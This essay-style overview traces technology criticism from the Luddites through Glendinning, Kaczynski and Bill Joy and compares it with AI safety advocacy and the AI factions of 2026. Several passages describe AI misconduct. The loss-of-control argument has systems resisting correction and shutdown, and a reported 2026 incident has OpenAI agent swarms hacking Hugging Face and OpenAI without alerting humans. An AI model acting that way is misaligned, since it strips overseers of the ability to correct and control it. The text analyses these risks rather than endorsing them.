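# Technology critique and AI safety advocacy: where the two movements overlap and diverge

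## Who the Luddites, the technology critics and the AI safety advocates are

Technology criticism is a body of writing and protest that treats machines as political. Critics argue that a power loom or a motorway changes who holds power, how people work and what they can refuse, so the people affected have good reason to argue about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocacy is a younger and narrower movement that campaigns publicly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many of its campaigners like technology in general. The two movements ask for some of the same things, such as limits on what AI companies may build, and their opponents tend to call both "Luddite".

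### The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between March 1811 and April 1817. The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames. Some hosiers, the merchants who employed them, had started using wide frames, which produced sheets of cheap fabric that were cut and sewn into stockings. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) says the knitters objected to these shoddy goods and to the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

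According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the knitters at first disabled frames without smashing them. In February and early March 1811 they broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, took out the jack-wires that a frame needs to run, and left them in local churches as hostages. They demanded that the hosiers pay fair prices for their work, use apprenticed labour, pay wages in cash instead of goods, and stop the production of wide-frame stockings. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham market place, and that night some of the crowd smashed about 60 frames at Arnold.

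The frame-breakers signed their letters as Ned Ludd, a general or king who apparently never existed. Within a year the name and the tactic had spread. Weavers around Manchester attacked steam-powered looms. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, broke the shearing frames that let less skilled workers do the same job.

The Luddites chose their targets with some care. Griffin writes that at Bulwell in November 1811, just after one of its men was shot dead, a group destroyed a hosier's wide frames and furniture but left the standard frames alone. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a letter of February 1812 in which a Nottingham magistrate told the government that resentment of hosiers who paid below the going price was "the leading feature" of the attacks. But a reward poster in the same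 collection describes a raid on five frames "working at the full price", whose workmen signed statements that they had no complaint, and the magistrate admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks.

In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) gave the standard explanation of machine breaking, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages without a strike fund, so an employer could easily replace a man who stopped work, but a replacement could not work on a smashed frame. Hobsbawm even claimed that the Midlands Luddites did not object to new machinery at all. His account fits the knitters of Nottinghamshire better than the croppers of Yorkshire, who could not bargain for a better price because the shearing frame made their skill unnecessary.

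Defenders of the machines argued that they created jobs. In a handbill that went round Manchester in March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" assured spinners and weavers that four times as many of them had work since machinery arrived, partly because little children could now earn their keep. The writer conceded that some men would lose by the change, but asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a 2023 essay, arguing that past automation had created more jobs than it eliminated. Even if the claim about total employment is correct, it offers little to an individual cropper in 1812.

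Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death, and the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm points out that this was a larger force than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. In April 1812, soldiers and Luddites fought at Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, and two Luddites died. Other Luddites then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The National Archives puts the executions of 1813 at 17 and describes arrests and executions as relatively few, but Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* gives a total of sixty to seventy hangings, which would require more than forty in other years. Soldiers and spies helped end the movement, but Binfield adds that the government also lifted its wartime trade restrictions, food prices eased, and some employers made concessions on wages and machines.

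England's rulers regarded Luddism as a blind and futile resistance to progress, and that view has lasted. "Luddite" now means, in Griffin's words, someone "unthinkingly unwilling" to take up new technology. NPR's *Get with the times*, from June 2026, quotes the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". The journalist Brian Merchant replies there that the real Luddites opposed exploitation. Binfield considers it a mistake to use "Luddism" outside its own time, whether to insult people or to rally them. His objection also applies to the neo-Luddites, who have claimed the frame-breakers as forebears since about 1990, when the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published a manifesto in their name.

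### Four technology critics

In the twentieth century, the argument over technology moved from workshops into books. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines, argued in his essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" (1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since antiquity: modest tools that people direct for themselves, and large centralised systems that are powerful because they turn people into components. His early examples of the second kind were the work armies of ancient kings.

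The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for the search for the most efficient method in every field, from factories to propaganda. In *The Technological Society* (1954 in French), he argued that technique had become autonomous. He reasoned that anyone who declines a more efficient method loses to someone who adopts it, so in practice nobody has a choice.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that some technologies require a particular form of rule. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which needs a rigid, closed chain of command even in a democracy. Neil Postman, a critic of the mass media, argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that a new technology changes the whole society around it rather than just adding to it. He wrote that Europe was a different Europe fifty years after the printing press was invented.

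None of the four called for a life without machines, but they differ on how much people can decide about technology. If Ellul is right, protest against a particular device is close to pointless, whereas Winner's argument gives people reason to ask what a device will require of them before they build it. The history of machine-breaking partly supports both views. According to Griffin, riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, a machine that spun many threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. So people did influence whether the machine was used, but only for about a decade.

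### What a critic may object to

A person who attacks a machine, in print or with a hammer, may be objecting to any of four things.

- One technology, whoever owns it. During the farm labourers' revolt of 1830 the crowds went after threshing machines, and around Hindon in Wiltshire, Hobsbawm notes, farmers put their own machines out to be broken.
- The owners of a technology and the uses they make of it. Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies of up to twenty-four spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use.
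- The speed of its arrival. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off certain experiments in splicing genes until the field had agreed on safety rules, and most of the work then resumed.
- The technological system as a whole. For a critic of this kind a car is inseparable from the oil wells, the roads and the suburbs laid out for drivers, so a cleaner car solves nothing.

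These objections lead to very different remedies. Someone who objects to a single technology wants it banned and can accept all others. An objection to owners and uses leads to wage laws, unions or public ownership, and an objection to speed leads to a pause. Only the objection to the whole system leads to dismantling it, as Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, demanded in his 1995 manifesto. People mix these objections. The Nottinghamshire knitters mostly objected to how certain hosiers used frames, but they also demanded an end to one product of one type of frame.

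### AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates make an objection to one technology, to its speed, or to both. The technology is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their central argument, the loss-of-control argument, runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. Engineers do not write the goals of such a system line by line. They train it on data and feedback, and nobody has a reliable way to check which goals the training produced.
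3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more money, computers and access. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist correction, with no malice involved.
4. A system that plans and persuades better than people do could win that contest.
5. People might then never regain control. They could die, or lose any say in what happens next, and they would not get a second attempt.

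Sceptics dispute different steps. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* cites Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun has for years dismissed the existential dangers the other two warn of as overblown. However, steps 2 and 3 now look less speculative. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes how swarms of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. This is good evidence that developers can fail to control their systems, but much weaker evidence for step 5, because people did find out and the companies reported the incidents themselves.

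Five organisations do much of the campaigning. The Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, is known for open letters, including one in 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. The same year, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, got scientists and company heads to sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that holds street protests and wants an international pause. ControlAI lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent most of its history on mathematical research into making advanced AI safe. In 2024 it made policy and public persuasion its priority, and it now argues for an international halt.

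AI ethics groups start from harms that have already happened. The Algorithmic Justice League grew out of Joy Buolamwini's research on facial-analysis software that misread darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Texas Public Radio's list of the ethicists' concerns includes biased hiring software, exploited workers, mass surveillance and the environmental cost of data centres. Its leading example of an ethicist is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the flaws of large language models. Some ethicists argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from people AI is hurting now. Safety advocates reply that today's harms are limited because today's systems are limited. Seton Hill University's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2023) makes this point more bluntly, describing current systems as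 in a sense "stupid" and predicting that they would not stay that way. The two theories of danger can be compatible, but the ethicists object largely to who owns AI and how it is used, and a pause on superintelligence would not fix a biased hiring program.

### The factions of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 journalists and political organisers were publishing guides to who believed what about AI. Each guide uses its own groupings, and few of the people in them chose their labels. Texas Public Radio describes six groups: "safetyists" such as Hinton; effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that tries to do the most good possible and has put much of its money into AI risk; AI ethicists; accelerationists and their allies on the "tech right", who want AI built faster; a populist right; and people who regard AI as a "normal technology". *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground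 Institute guide updated three days after the American midterm elections in November, lists a different six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists (from the part of Donald Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies) and Pragmatists.

The classifications also differ on where individuals belong. Texas Public Radio counts Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although it describes altruists as the funders and safetyists as the researchers and campaigners, which would make him a safetyist. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the Higher Ground guide, places him and MIRI in the AI Safety faction, where they are at odds with the AI company Anthropic and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The Standard uses only three groups, doomers, boosters and a cautious middle, and counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a doomer even though his company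 builds some of the most powerful systems in the world. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* groups executives by whether they want to slow down, and lists those who have changed position separately, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Gage's most useful addition is the AI Populists, who oppose the AI industry over power, wealth, jobs and burdens on local communities. She writes that other factions differ over what AI is, while this one asks "who has power?" The AI Populists think most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy and climate damage that come with it, an objection much like the Nottinghamshire knitters'. They can ally with MAGA Populists against data centres, as they did in local votes that November, and with safety advocates on rules for AI companies.

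Shared vocabulary makes such alliances look closer than they are. In Gage's glossary, "safety" means extinction risk to AI safety advocates, bias and discrimination to ethicists, and the protection of children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees the word as cover for rules that would favour the biggest firms. Safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing the models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

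## Two neo-Luddite manifestos: Glendinning in 1990 and Kaczynski in 1995

Chellis Glendinning's *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, the founding text of neo-Luddism, appeared in the magazine *Utne Reader* in March 1990 and is online at The Anarchist Library. Five years later the Washington Post printed a much longer manifesto by Ted Kaczynski, who had threatened to kill again if nobody published it. Both writers thought that modern technology had escaped the control of the people who live with it. Glendinning wanted to dismantle six kinds of technology and develop better ones, but Kaczynski thought it was impossible to keep some technologies and reject others. If he was right, AI safety advocates who fear one technology and welcome the rest are mistaken.

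### Glendinning's principles and her list

Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who became the best-known neo-Luddite of the 1990s, wrote in *The Neo-Luddites* (The Anarchist Library) that Glendinning wanted to give legitimacy to people who distrusted the new technology and to prepare for a fuller statement of their goals. In *a book-blog mired in irony*, Glendinning (2012) recalled that before the internet people felt more at home in the world and were "far more given to bold language".

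Glendinning begins with the English Luddites, who in her account defended an older world of guilds, villages and families against laissez-faire capitalism. She barely mentions the Nottinghamshire knitters' dispute over prices. She then turns to recent protests. Students at Berkeley had kicked and smashed television sets, and a Los Angeles businesswoman had walked onto an air force base and attacked a weapons computer with a crowbar, bolt cutters, a hammer and a cordless drill.

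Her manifesto has three principles:

1. Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology. Technology is part of human creativity, and they oppose only the kinds that destroy lives and communities or that come from a worldview devoted to rationality, possessions and technical progress.
2. All technologies are political. Glendinning takes this from Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive who wanted to abolish television. Television entertains households, but it also gives corporations a way to expand their markets and influence what people think.
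3. The personal view of technology is dangerously limited. People who say they could not live without a word processor are leaving out the workers poisoned in electronics plants and the power that companies gain from databases.

She then names the technologies to dismantle:

- nuclear technologies, which she says cause disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle;
- chemical technologies, which produce synthetic and often poisonous substances and leave permanent waste;
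- genetic engineering, which she expects to release dangerous mutagens;
- television, "a centralized mind-controlling force";
- electromagnetic technologies, whose radiation she blames for stress and disease;
- computers, which she says sicken people, strengthen central political power and cut their users off from direct experience.

Glendinning wants to replace the technologies she opposes with community solar, wind and water power, organic farming, methods of resolving conflicts, and tools that their users can understand and help design.

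This list is hard to reconcile with the first principle. Her description of chemical technologies would cover most medicines and fertilisers as well as pesticides, and "electromagnetic technologies" could mean anything from radar to household wiring. She makes no exception for hospital computers. Her claim not to be against technology holds only because she follows Lewis Mumford in counting techniques and social organisation, even mediation between neighbours, as technology. Hardly anyone is against technology in that sense, but Glendinning opposed most of what her readers in 1990 would have called technology. Dismantling the chemical industry would also deprive her communities of solar panels, which are semiconductor devices made with synthetic chemicals, and leave them with solar water heaters at best.

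One of Glendinning's own examples points towards a more selective policy. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device of the early 1970s, made large profits and injured many women. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States in 1974, and doctors went on fitting other designs. The case supports her recommendation to ask who profits from a device and who gets hurt, but it does not support abolishing whole branches of industry.

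Other neo-Luddites were more relaxed. Theodore Roszak, a historian of the 1960s counterculture, admitted in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films, electricity and even good television, and that he was typing on a word processor while worrying about dependence on computers. He asked whether a neo-Luddite could make so many compromises and answered yes.

### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski was a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who lived alone in a cabin in Montana. He signed himself FC, for "Freedom Club", and wrote as "we", although he had no accomplices. As FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he spends many pages on the psychology of left-wing activists, whom he despised. The case against technology does not need those pages. It goes roughly like this:

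1. People need goals that take effort, some independence in pursuing them, and a fair rate of success. Kaczynski calls this the power process.
2. Industrial society disrupts it. Most people can get food and shelter by turning up to work and obeying, while their safety depends on strangers, such as whoever maintains the nearest nuclear plant. They fill the gap with "surrogate activities", including sport, careers and most of science, which he thinks seldom satisfy.
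3. Freedom means controlling the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, alone or in a small group.
4. Advanced technology rules this out, because production requires huge numbers of people to cooperate under rules. When a decision affects a million people, each has on average a millionth of the say.
5. Modern technology is a single system, so nobody can remove its bad parts and keep the good ones.
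6. Compromises do not last. Each new device looks harmless on its own, people come to depend on it, and society then changes so that they must use it.
7. Reform will therefore fail, and only the destruction of the industrial system can restore freedom.

Kaczynski admits that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, since the world could not feed its population without advanced technology. He responds that the system may collapse anyway, that a later collapse would be worse, and that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life.

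Kaczynski offers little evidence that people in pre-industrial societies were more content, and he defines freedom so strictly that someone who votes, travels and says what she likes is still unfree if a large organisation supplies her food. Anyone who would accept that dependence in exchange for antibiotics has no reason to follow the argument past step 3. But step 5 is the important one for people who fear one technology in particular.

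### Whether the good parts can be separated from the bad

Kaczynski's main example is medicine. Medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich industrial society can build. He concludes that nobody can have much medical progress without the whole technological system "and everything that goes with it".

Kaczynski's conclusion does not follow. Hospital scanners and guided missiles both need a chip industry, but scanners do not need missiles. Someone who wants scanners must keep the chip industry but can give up the missiles. Kaczynski would have to show that no technology can be removed without bringing down the rest, and he does not try to. People kept their refrigerators after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

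Kaczynski makes a better argument in step 6, which is about politics and does not require the parts to depend on one another. He imagines a powerful man who demands a piece of his weaker neighbour's land, settles for half of what he asked, and keeps coming back until he owns all of it. His real example is the car, which nobody had to own at first. Then cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work or the shops, and even those who still walked had to stop at traffic lights. He expects laws to fail in the same way. A society might ban the genetic engineering of human beings, but the technique would remain available and the ban would sooner or later lapse.

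That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to halt superintelligence, because some government or company can start again as long as the chip factories and the expertise exist. But some rules last longer than others, and a ban that holds for only fifty years is still worth having. Kaczynski's alternative has the same weakness. He says that people might eventually rebuild industrial society, and that nobody can control events 500 or 1,000 years ahead.

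Kaczynski also concedes that industrial society may one day solve its environmental problems, because doing so is in the system's long-term interest, whereas preserving freedom is not. An AI that killed everyone would not be in the system's interest either, so by his reasoning governments and companies have a motive to prevent it. Selective restraint should therefore be easier to achieve when the aim is to prevent extinction than when it is to preserve the autonomy he cared about.

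Kaczynski divided technology into two kinds, small-scale and organisation-dependent. Small-scale technology, such as a water wheel or a smith's steel, needs no outside help, and it survived the fall of Rome. Organisation-dependent technology, such as the Roman aqueducts or the modern refrigerator, fails when the society around it does. He wanted to eliminate only the second kind. Glendinning made a similar distinction when she asked for technologies on a scale that users could understand, though she hoped to achieve this without a collapse.

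The inseparability argument is stronger when the same product does both good and harm. An AI model that can help a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison, and nobody can remove one ability and keep the other. Even so, a ban on superintelligence would allow a narrow program that predicts protein shapes.

### The passage on intelligent machines

Kaczynski also asks what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. He sees two possibilities.

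Kaczynski considers the possibility that people will let machines make all the decisions. He expects this would happen gradually, without the machines seizing power or people handing it over on purpose. People would let machines decide more and more because the machines get better results, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. By then, he writes of the machines, "turning them off would amount to suicide".

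Alternatively, humans might stay in control, but a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite could exterminate everybody else. A humane elite might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. An elite of soft-hearted liberals would give everyone food, a wholesome hobby and treatment for discontent. Kaczynski grants that people might be happy under such care, but says they would have "the status of domestic animals".

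Like today's loss-of-control argument, the drift scenario ends with people losing control, but it does not require a system that has unintended goals and resists correction. Kaczynski's machines could do exactly what people asked, and people would still lose the ability to manage without them. Some AI safety researchers now take this possibility seriously, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a detailed version in a 2025 paper, calling it "gradual disempowerment". The elite scenario is closer to what AI Populists fear, since it depends on who owns the machines.

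Kaczynski draws a very different conclusion from these dangers than AI safety advocates do. Many of them would count it as a success if a reliable AI kept everyone healthy and provided for, but Kaczynski considers this a form of captivity. He also objects to the outcome if AI research fails, because machines would still replace the least skilled workers and employers would demand ever more training and docility from the rest. His objection to industrial society therefore does not depend on whether anyone builds superintelligence, and in every case he advises people to "dump the whole stinking system". The computer scientist Bill Joy, who quoted the passage in *Wired* in 2000, shared much of the fear but wanted to give up only a few technologies.

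### Why the newspapers printed the text

Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded 23 between 1978 and 1995, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer shop in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. In June 1995 Kaczynski sent his 35,000-word manifesto to the New York Times and the Washington Post. He offered to stop killing if they printed it, but reserved the option of destroying property. If they refused, he threatened to mail another bomb "with intent to kill".

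The Post printed the whole manifesto on 19 September as a pull-out. The New York Times reported that day that Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI had asked for it to be published, hoping to end the murders. Reno also thought a reader might recognise the author. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the Times, reasoned that if the killing stopped, the papers would have made a good bargain, and if it continued, they would have lost only some newsprint.

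Many journalists disagreed. Critics said the papers had let a murderer decide what they printed, that other violent people would copy him, and that editors who publish at the government's request give up some of their independence. Kaczynski's text supports the first two complaints. He says that an essay by an unknown writer would have disappeared among everything else in the media, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people".

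Publication did lead to his capture. His brother David, whose wife Linda Patrik had already suspected Ted, recognised the ideas and phrasing and contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, so nobody knows whether he would have kept his promise. There is also some support for the critics' fear of imitation, although a few cases cannot show what would have happened if the papers had refused to publish. An unauthorised paperback of the manifesto reached the best-seller lists, and elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* describes an arrest in Rome in April 2026 over alleged plans for attacks like Kaczynski's.

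Non-violent neo-Luddites suffered from being associated with Kaczynski. Ten days after his arrest, they met in Barnesville, Ohio, for what they called the Second Luddite Congress. In *Beardless in Barnesville*, Glenn (1996) recalled seeing Kaczynski's face in newspapers everywhere on his way there and expecting to meet publicity seekers who typed their manifestos on laptops. The congress issued a manifesto, much of it by Sale, that defined neo-Luddites as people who reject violence.

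### Sale, *Wired* and the $1,000 bet

Sale also knew how to get publicity. In January 1995 he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at a forum held by *Utne Reader*. The magazine's *The Luddites are Back* points out that no police officer turned up, because everyone knew it was a performance. The same year he published *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites that ends by warning that industrial civilisation would collapse within a few decades.

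*Wired* sent its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, to interview Sale. Kelly opened by asking what the Luddites had achieved other than arson and vandalism, a question that Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* takes as a sign of how hard it was to free the Luddite name from its violent reputation. Kelly then pressed Sale for the date of the collapse, and Sale said 2020. Kelly produced a cheque for $1,000 and bet that the world would not be even close to such a disaster by then, and Sale accepted. They agreed on three signs of collapse: a worldwide currency crash, war between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental disasters. William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, agreed to hold the cheques and judge the result.

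Patrick ruled at the end of 2020 that Kelly had narrowly won. The world economy had plainly not collapsed. Patrick leaned towards Sale on the environment, after a year of major fires and storms, and found the question of conflict between rich and poor much harder to decide. Sale refused to concede, arguing that the world had moved much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's.

Kelly deserved to win, since Sale had predicted that all three disasters would come together. The result counts against Sale as a forecaster but has little bearing on neo-Luddism in general, because none of Glendinning's principles depends on civilisation ending by a particular year. In *Wired*, however, an argument about who controls technology had become a bet on whether civilisation would collapse, and the magazine's readers encountered neo-Luddism as a failed prophecy. AI safety advocates who put a date on superintelligence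 take the same risk. Kaczynski was more cautious than Sale. He gave the industrial system 40 to 100 years to overcome its crisis or break down, so his forecast cannot be judged until 2035 at the earliest.

### Anti-Tech Resistance and Paul Kingsnorth

Kaczynski's ideas have both violent and non-violent followers. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) opens with a mail bomb that injured two scientists at a Mexican technical university in 2011, and describes a radical fringe that promotes violent struggle against technological civilisation. Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), founded in France in 2022, takes much of its theory from Kaczynski's books but campaigns openly through workshops, debates and blockades. It wants a revolution that sets off a cascading failure of industrial technology, followed by a return to pre-industrial tools.

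In November 2024 Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR) blockaded European Cyber Week, a conference in Rennes that covered military and civil uses of AI. Its press release called the development of AI a "delirious" threat to the human species, in language close to PauseAI's. ATR also complained that the digital sector produces 3 to 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and that two chip makers in the Isère region pollute 29,000 cubic metres of water a day. But PauseAI's plan relies on governments, whereas ATR wants to bring down the industrial system that governments run on, and it has little patience with other critics of AI. In February 2025 its members disrupted a counter-summit on AI in Paris because the organisers had invited the city's mayor, Anne Hidalgo, whom they accused of being a pro-AI technocrat. ATR appears to be following Kaczynski's advice that revolutionaries should let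 no other goal compete with the destruction of the system.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who lives in Ireland, is closer to Glendinning. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the combined growth of state power, money and technology, which he thinks uproots people from their past, their places and their religion. Like Glendinning, he thinks the problem is a worldview, so removing individual devices would not solve it. He wrote in a 2012 essay that he found Kaczynski's arguments disturbingly convincing, but he rejects the violence.

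Kingsnorth sees AI as the point towards which the Machine has been heading. He is an Orthodox Christian, and he takes seriously the idea that people are building a body for a spiritual power that wishes them harm. He advises a kind of asceticism, in which some people draw a firm line, for example by refusing smartphones and AI, and others withdraw from digital technology altogether. Glendinning's third principle is an objection to this advice, since a novelist who refuses to use a chatbot does not affect what an AI company trains next. Kingsnorth does not expect politics to defeat the Machine, so he can accept that limit more easily than a campaigner could. Solving the control problem would not satisfy him either, because he objects to the attempt to build a substitute for God, however well it behaves.

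## Bill Joy's essay in Wired, 2000

In April 2000, *Wired* ran a cover story by Bill Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was the chief scientist and a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and he had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped develop the programming language Java. He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) could drive humanity to extinction (Joy, 2000). He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the parts of these fields that are too dangerous, including some of the most promising research in the world. Kaczynski had said that nobody could make such a choice. Joy's critics, many of whom shared his love of technology, mainly disputed how much people could give up.

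### A passage in Kurzweil's book

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could never be conscious. Joy had always thought such ideas belonged to science fiction. But he respected Kurzweil, who had built the first reading machine for the blind, and he left with part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

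The passage that troubled Joy most was about intelligent machines, and he learned only when he turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". But Joy also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Afterwards he gave the book to friends and watched their reaction as they found out who had written the passage.

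Joy was right to take Kaczynski's argument seriously, since Kaczynski's murders don't make it any weaker. But Joy took less from it than the long quotation suggests. Kaczynski's passage describes people drifting into dependence without any accident or attack, while Joy mostly feared accidents and attacks. He also ignored Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. If that claim were true, relinquishment would be pointless.

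Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Joy a more direct argument for extinction. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after placental mammals arrived from the north. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss this with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose technical knowledge he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy.

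### The case for relinquishment

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may become billions. He borrowed "white plague" from a Frank Herbert novel to describe a man-made disease that kills selectively. He took "gray goo" from nanotechnologists, their name for tiny machines that escape from a laboratory and destroy the living world by multiplying.

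He then asked who could cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons usually needed large facilities. He wrote of the new technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." That was an exaggeration. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The obstacles have shrunk since then. By 2017 a small Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. But the team were expert virologists, so even this took much more than published knowledge.

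Joy also argued that governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit and had no financial incentive to publicise the dangers. This makes the dangers harder to contain and the technologies harder to relinquish, because giving them up could deprive people of medicines, whereas closing a government weapons laboratory would not.

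Joy considered two alternatives, leaving Earth and building shields. He rejected the first partly because most people would have to stay behind. For the second, Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system might attack the living world, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also claimed that shields against robots and engineered diseases would be at least as dangerous as the threats. That is hard to believe of disease, because vaccines, air filters and laboratories that monitor for new outbreaks are much safer than a plague. These defenses may arrive too late or fail, but they are a realistic alternative that Joy dismissed in a few lines.

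That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted to enforce it through verification on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites. His model was the verification regime for biological weapons, although the treaty that bans them doesn't provide for inspections. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules. Joy admitted that companies would lose some of their secrecy and individuals some of their privacy.

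Joy did not specify which research should stop. He approved of golden rice, a crop with an added gene for vitamin A, if its developers took proper care, so he cannot have wanted to end all genetic engineering. But he wrote so broadly about the three fields that readers could easily think he wanted to shut them down.

### "I am not a Luddite"

Joy preceded this declaration with several paragraphs about his career, which he offered as evidence. He added that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life". His model of good sense was his grandmother, who was a nurse for almost 70 years. She opposed the overuse of antibiotics but welcomed the treatments that helped her diabetic husband.

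Joy uses "Luddite" in its popular sense, to mean an enemy of progress. He also has little in common with the historical Luddites, since he hardly discusses wages or working conditions. Towards the end, though, he sounds more like the technology critics. He quotes Thoreau on being rich in proportion to the number of things we can afford to let alone, doubts that material progress makes people happy, and asks readers to look beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth". This is not his main argument, however, because a safe form of nanotechnology would have satisfied him.

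The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer replied to Joy in a Canadian newspaper in March 2000, and he still called the essay an "antitechnology manifesto" in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (Sawyer, 2015). The description does not fit Joy, who said in a *Wired* interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), that he was having a twelve-foot-wide meditation wall built for his New York apartment, with a small computer behind each of its projectors.

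### Kurzweil on broad and narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such machines were impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. Kaczynski would renounce all technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, would renounce whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, banning particular dangerous designs while letting the rest of a field continue.

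Ray Kurzweil had two practical objections to giving up whole fields of technology. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation in many industries, so there was no single project to stop, and that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He also asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments.

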